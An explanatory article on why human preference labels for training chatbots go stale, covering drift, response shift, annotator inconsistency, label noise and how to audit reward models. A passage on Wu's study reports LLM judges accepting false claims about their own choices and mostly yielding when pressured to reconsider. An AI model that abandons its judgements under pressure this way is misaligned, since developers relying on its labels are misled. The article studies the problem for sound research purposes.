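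The evidence for this is limited, despite the number of votes. About two months is how long the pair of models in a typical vote stayed on the site, and 92 percent of the votes date from 2024. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9.4 points in the first months, when there were few votes and few models, and then levelled off. The data end in August 2024, and today's models are far better.

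Preferences can also change without changing the total, if the changes cancel out. If the stronger model had gained on coding questions and lost as much on travel questions, its overall share would have stayed the same, but old labels on both topics would be out of date.

Pairwise choices may also change as people learn what AI can do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. People will prefer the short road only if they trust the car's driving. In their human study, changing what people believed about an AI agent's abilities significantly changed which behaviour they preferred. The theory concerns agents that act step by step, but someone who comes to trust a coding assistant might likewise start to prefer the bolder of two plans.

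### New responses raise new questions

Response shift can make labels out of date even if tastes don't change, and developers have long dealt with it by collecting labels repeatedly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic had crowdworkers compare responses from its latest models, added the results to its existing data, and retrained both the reward models and the assistant. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), each cycle typically took a week. Anthropic wanted more comparisons between good responses, which were rare in the earlier data. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to those trained without the extra rounds.

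*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected over a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. As the model improved, annotators increasingly said that the two responses were about equally good. Such labels carry less information. With the 5 percent test and 80 percent power explained below, it takes about 29 labels to show that a 75 percent preference isn't due to chance, but about 194 for a 60 percent preference.

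Meta continued to use its old comparisons. It kept 1.5 million open-source pairs in the training mix throughout the work on Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds in which the reward model trained on all the preference data collected so far, while DPO used only the latest batches.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Meta, gives a rare measurement of how quickly reward models become outdated. It describes 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team trained a new reward model after each batch of human labels and tested it on earlier and later batches. The table shows how often each reward model's preferences matched the annotators' for responses to saved conversations.

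| Trained on labels up to | September 2024 batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model lost most of its advantage over guessing within a month. When annotators chatted with the characters live, reward models did even worse on later batches, at 50 to 55 percent. Memorisation would explain some of the gap if the test pairs for a batch were also among its training pairs, but the drop between batches is large.

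These figures look more like response shift than preference drift. The December model matched the September labels slightly more often than the September model did. If annotators had reversed many of their preferences in between, training on the new labels should have made the model worse at predicting the old ones. This isn't conclusive, because a large model could perhaps tell the batches apart and learn both. The prompts also changed from batch to batch, though Meta kept its annotation guidelines nearly constant.

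*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that training makes the problem worse because it moves the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly, including kinds of response that were rare in the labelled data, where the scores are least reliable. Meta's twelfth version is an example. On user conversations, the reward model scored it higher than the previous version 70.7 percent of the time, well above the usual 50 to 65 percent, but on internal conversations the figure was only 43.7 percent. In a live test, a measure of how much active users engaged with the chatbot fell by 2.9 percent.

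That version also used far more emojis, and only new human comparisons can show when people find them excessive. Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data, and has since tried to keep the reward model's win rate below 65 percent so that each version stays closer to responses that people have judged.

### Whether the current model must write the responses

Developers commonly assume that the best preference data come from the model they are training or a closely related one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, calls the need for such data "not well documented". Experiments since 2025 suggest that this need depends on how far the model's training has progressed.

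Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, trained three models with DPO, using either existing responses from a public dataset or the model's own responses. The same AI preference model labelled both sets, so the labels reflected the same preferences. The table shows the models' length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares their answers with reference answers.

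| Model | Before training | After training on existing responses | After training on its own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 24.6% | 27.7% | 34.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 8.1% | 20.8% | 13.7% |
| Phi-2 | 5.8% | 6.0% | 4.2% |
| Zephyr-7B, second round | 20.8% | 23.8% | 33.3% |

Llama-3 gained three times as much from its own responses as from existing ones. Zephyr at first gained less than half as much from its own responses as from existing ones, but after a round of training on existing responses, it gained more from its own. Sun, Li and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, which its own responses may not provide, and later needs good examples close to what it already writes. A developer with a weak model can therefore benefit from old pairs, while one with a well-trained model has more reason to collect new ones.

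*CroCo* (2026) found a similar advantage for a model's own responses. When the 9-billion-parameter model EuroLLM trained on another model's responses, its scores rose by at most 1.7 points and often didn't rise at all. When it trained on its own responses, it improved in 10 of 14 settings.

Neither experiment shows that people have to label the new responses. An AI preference model supplied all the labels for the table above, and Llama-3 still improved by almost ten points. But a developer who wants to match human preferences needs some evidence that the AI labeller agrees with people about the new responses, and Meta's reward models often disagreed with them.

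New prompts can help too. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of a chatbot with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and one on prompts from older versions. In a live test, engagement among active users was 10.6 percent higher for the copy trained on recent prompts. Engagement can differ from preference, since people can spend a long time on something they wouldn't recommend.

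Collecting human labels on every change to the model would be slow and expensive. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a compromise in which the developer generates one batch of responses from a recent version before training and mixes it with older data. But Lambert says that annotation vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and that a typical contract delivers labels over six weeks, so a developer may have to keep buying labels on responses from a model they no longer want.

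### Missed swaps and misleading accuracy

People can also give inconsistent labels without having changed their minds. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online workers to compare 20 pairs of AI responses each. After some choices, Wu showed workers the response they had chosen on a new page and asked them to explain the decision. On four trials per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response instead. Workers failed to report the swap, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, in 91 percent of these 200 trials, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

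One worker chose an answer explaining why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the other answer was substituted for it, the worker praised that answer as specific and accurate, even though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. Workers' justifications drew on the substituted answer in only 21 percent of the swapped trials, and on the answer they had really chosen in about 35 percent. Most of the other justifications were too vague to trace to either answer.

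The 91 percent is not an error rate for preference labels, because annotation software doesn't normally swap people's choices and the workers couldn't see both responses when they wrote their explanations. The experiment shows that asking annotators to justify their labels is a poor way to catch recording mistakes, and that many choices between chatbot answers may be weakly held.

Using an LLM judge doesn't solve this problem. Wu calmly told 15 judges that they had chosen the other response. Nine almost always noticed, but the other six accepted the false claim in 4 to 33 percent of trials. When Wu instead said the other response was much better and asked the judges to reconsider, the median judge gave in 91 percent of the time.

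Wu then tested how bad labels affect a reward model by swapping the winner and loser in a random share of Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs, leaving the test labels unchanged. For a reward model with 86 million parameters, swapping 10 percent of the labels reduced accuracy by only 0.9 points. Swapping 20 percent reduced it by 2.5, and swapping 30 percent reduced it by 4.5.

Accuracy holds up because it counts only which response scores higher. Suppose that people prefer A to B with probability p, and a share e of the labels are swapped at random. A then wins a share

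e + (1 − 2e)p

of the labels. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, A wins 68 percent of them instead of 80. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels still puts A ahead, but the difference between the scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75. In Wu's experiment, the average difference fell by half when about 16 percent of the labels were swapped. For a larger model with 2 billion parameters, it took about 33 percent.

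Individual verdicts also change more than the small falls in accuracy suggest. With 30 percent of labels swapped, the smaller reward model disagreed with the same model trained on unswapped labels on about 20 percent of test pairs. When Wu swapped only the closest calls, it disagreed on 40 percent. People are least consistent about close calls, so real labelling errors may do more damage than random ones.

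Swapping labels also made the reward models worse at choosing responses. Wu had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 responses to a prompt, then scored its choices with the clean reward model. Having more responses to choose from helped less as more labels were swapped, and didn't help at all when half were swapped. Yet every reward model's own scores for its choices kept rising as the number of responses grew.

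A developer who monitors only accuracy could easily miss this, because accuracy on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, more than the whole effect of swapping a tenth of the training labels. Preference drift can be even harder to detect, because a reward model can reproduce outdated preferences without losing accuracy if the training and test labels are equally old. The developer should test on recent human labels and monitor both the average score difference and how often a new reward model ranks a pair in the opposite order from an old one. Wu found that statistical comparisons could detect even 10 percent corruption, but they required either several trained models or a reference model known to be clean.

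### Telling drift from ordinary disagreement

People often give different answers when asked the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 percent. Agreement was 74 percent when they had first called one answer much better and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Few tastes change in three days, so most of this inconsistency is probably noise. The sample is small, so the 68 percent figure has a standard error of at least five percentage points.

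Inconsistency is also common across similar questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of human scores for chatbot responses. It counted two scores from the same annotator as conflicting if they differed by at least 15 points on similar prompts. The typical annotator gave conflicting scores in more than half of their pairs of similar prompts. Some of these differences may be reasonable, since similar prompts aren't identical.

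If a developer has people re-judge last year's pairs and 32 percent of the verdicts change, that alone is not evidence of drift, because the three-day test found the same rate of change. The developer needs a baseline, either from repeating some comparisons after a few days or from having two people judge the same pairs now.

Noise also hides real change. A person who picks their usual favourite 80 percent of the time will make the same choice both times in 68 percent of repeated comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²). If their preference has since reversed in a tenth of the pairs, agreement falls only to 64.4 percent. Detecting that fall reliably would take about 1,340 repeated comparisons.

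The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Suppose people re-judge 200 pairs of a short and a long answer, and 64 verdicts change. If preferences are stable, about 32 should move in each direction, whatever the original split. If 48 move towards the long answer and 16 towards the short one, the imbalance is very unlikely to be due to chance. This test works only if the developer chose the pairs without looking at the old verdicts. Picking only pairs that the short answer had won would make noise look like a shift towards long answers.

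Knowing which judgements changed also helps distinguish drift from noise. *Moral Change or Noise?* found that people answered repeated moral questions less consistently when the questions were harder, and that different people also agreed less about those questions. Changes confined to close calls therefore suggest noise. Drift is more likely if people reverse choices that nearly everyone used to make.

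### Using frozen reference pairs

Frozen reference pairs give a developer a fixed baseline for measuring change. Chen and colleagues tested how well they work on 18 models with at least 10,000 votes each. Before correction, 17 of the 18 seemed to be getting significantly worse, and the average rise in "both are bad" votes was 1.40 points a month. For each model, the team then measured the monthly change in votes on pairs that didn't include it, and subtracted that change from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise to 0.19 points a month, about 86 percent less. Three models still showed a significant rise, and one showed a fall.

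Suppose users reject 17 percent of a chatbot's answers in January and 23 percent in May. If rejections of the reference answers rose by five points over the same months, only one of the six points can be attributed to the chatbot itself. The correction assumes that users' standards rise equally for both sets of answers. It also leaves out a real drop in user satisfaction that the developer may care about. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the corrected and uncorrected figures together.

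Arena's reference models still answered new prompts every month. A stricter test would save the prompts and responses as well, to show whether verdicts on individual pairs had changed. Annotators should judge which response in each pair is better and whether each is acceptable. The developer can then compare the results with those for new responses.

| What the developer finds | Most likely change |
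|---|---|
| On frozen pairs, choices move mainly in one direction | Preference drift |
| On frozen pairs, choices stay the same but people accept fewer responses | Standard drift |
| The reward model still matches people on frozen pairs but not on new responses | Response shift |

A new group of annotators could also produce the first two patterns. Keeping some of the same annotators from one round to the next helps rule this out.

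### How many labels an audit needs

Suppose that a reward model is known to agree with people on 75 percent of comparisons, and the developer wants to know if agreement has fallen to 70 percent. If preferences reversed in a tenth of comparisons, agreement would fall by this much. The developer accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the fall. The number of labels required is

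n = (1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30))² / 0.05²

or about 610. At $1.30 each, they cost $793. The price rises steeply for smaller changes.

| Agreement falls from 75% to | Labels needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 157 | $204 |
| 70% | 610 | $793 |
| 73% | 3,740 | $4,860 |

These figures assume that the 75 percent is exact. If it is an estimate from a sample the same size as the audit, detecting the five-point fall takes about 1,250 labels in each sample, and the new sample alone costs about $1,630.

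The formula also assumes that the labels are independent, but 610 labels from six people in one week are not. In the Arena data, the standard error of the main estimate more than doubled when it allowed for events that affected all the votes in a given week. A developer should spread an audit over several weeks and many annotators, and have more than one person judge some of the pairs. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against one annotator's labels, its accuracy was about 59 percent both before and after training. On pairs where three annotators agreed, its accuracy rose from 67 to 71 percent.

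An audit of overall agreement can miss a large change in a small topic. If people reverse all their preferences on a topic that makes up 5 percent of comparisons, overall agreement falls by only 2.5 points, and detecting that drop reliably would take about 2,400 labels. Within the topic, agreement would fall from 75 to 25 percent, and ten labels from that topic would be enough to detect the change about nine times in ten. Part of the budget should therefore go to small samples from fast-changing topics.

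Frequent checks produce false alarms. A developer who repeats the 610-label audit every month for a year has about a one-in-four chance that at least one audit will show a fall, even if nothing changes. A single bad result is a reason to buy a second, smaller batch of labels on the suspect comparisons before paying to retrain the reward model.
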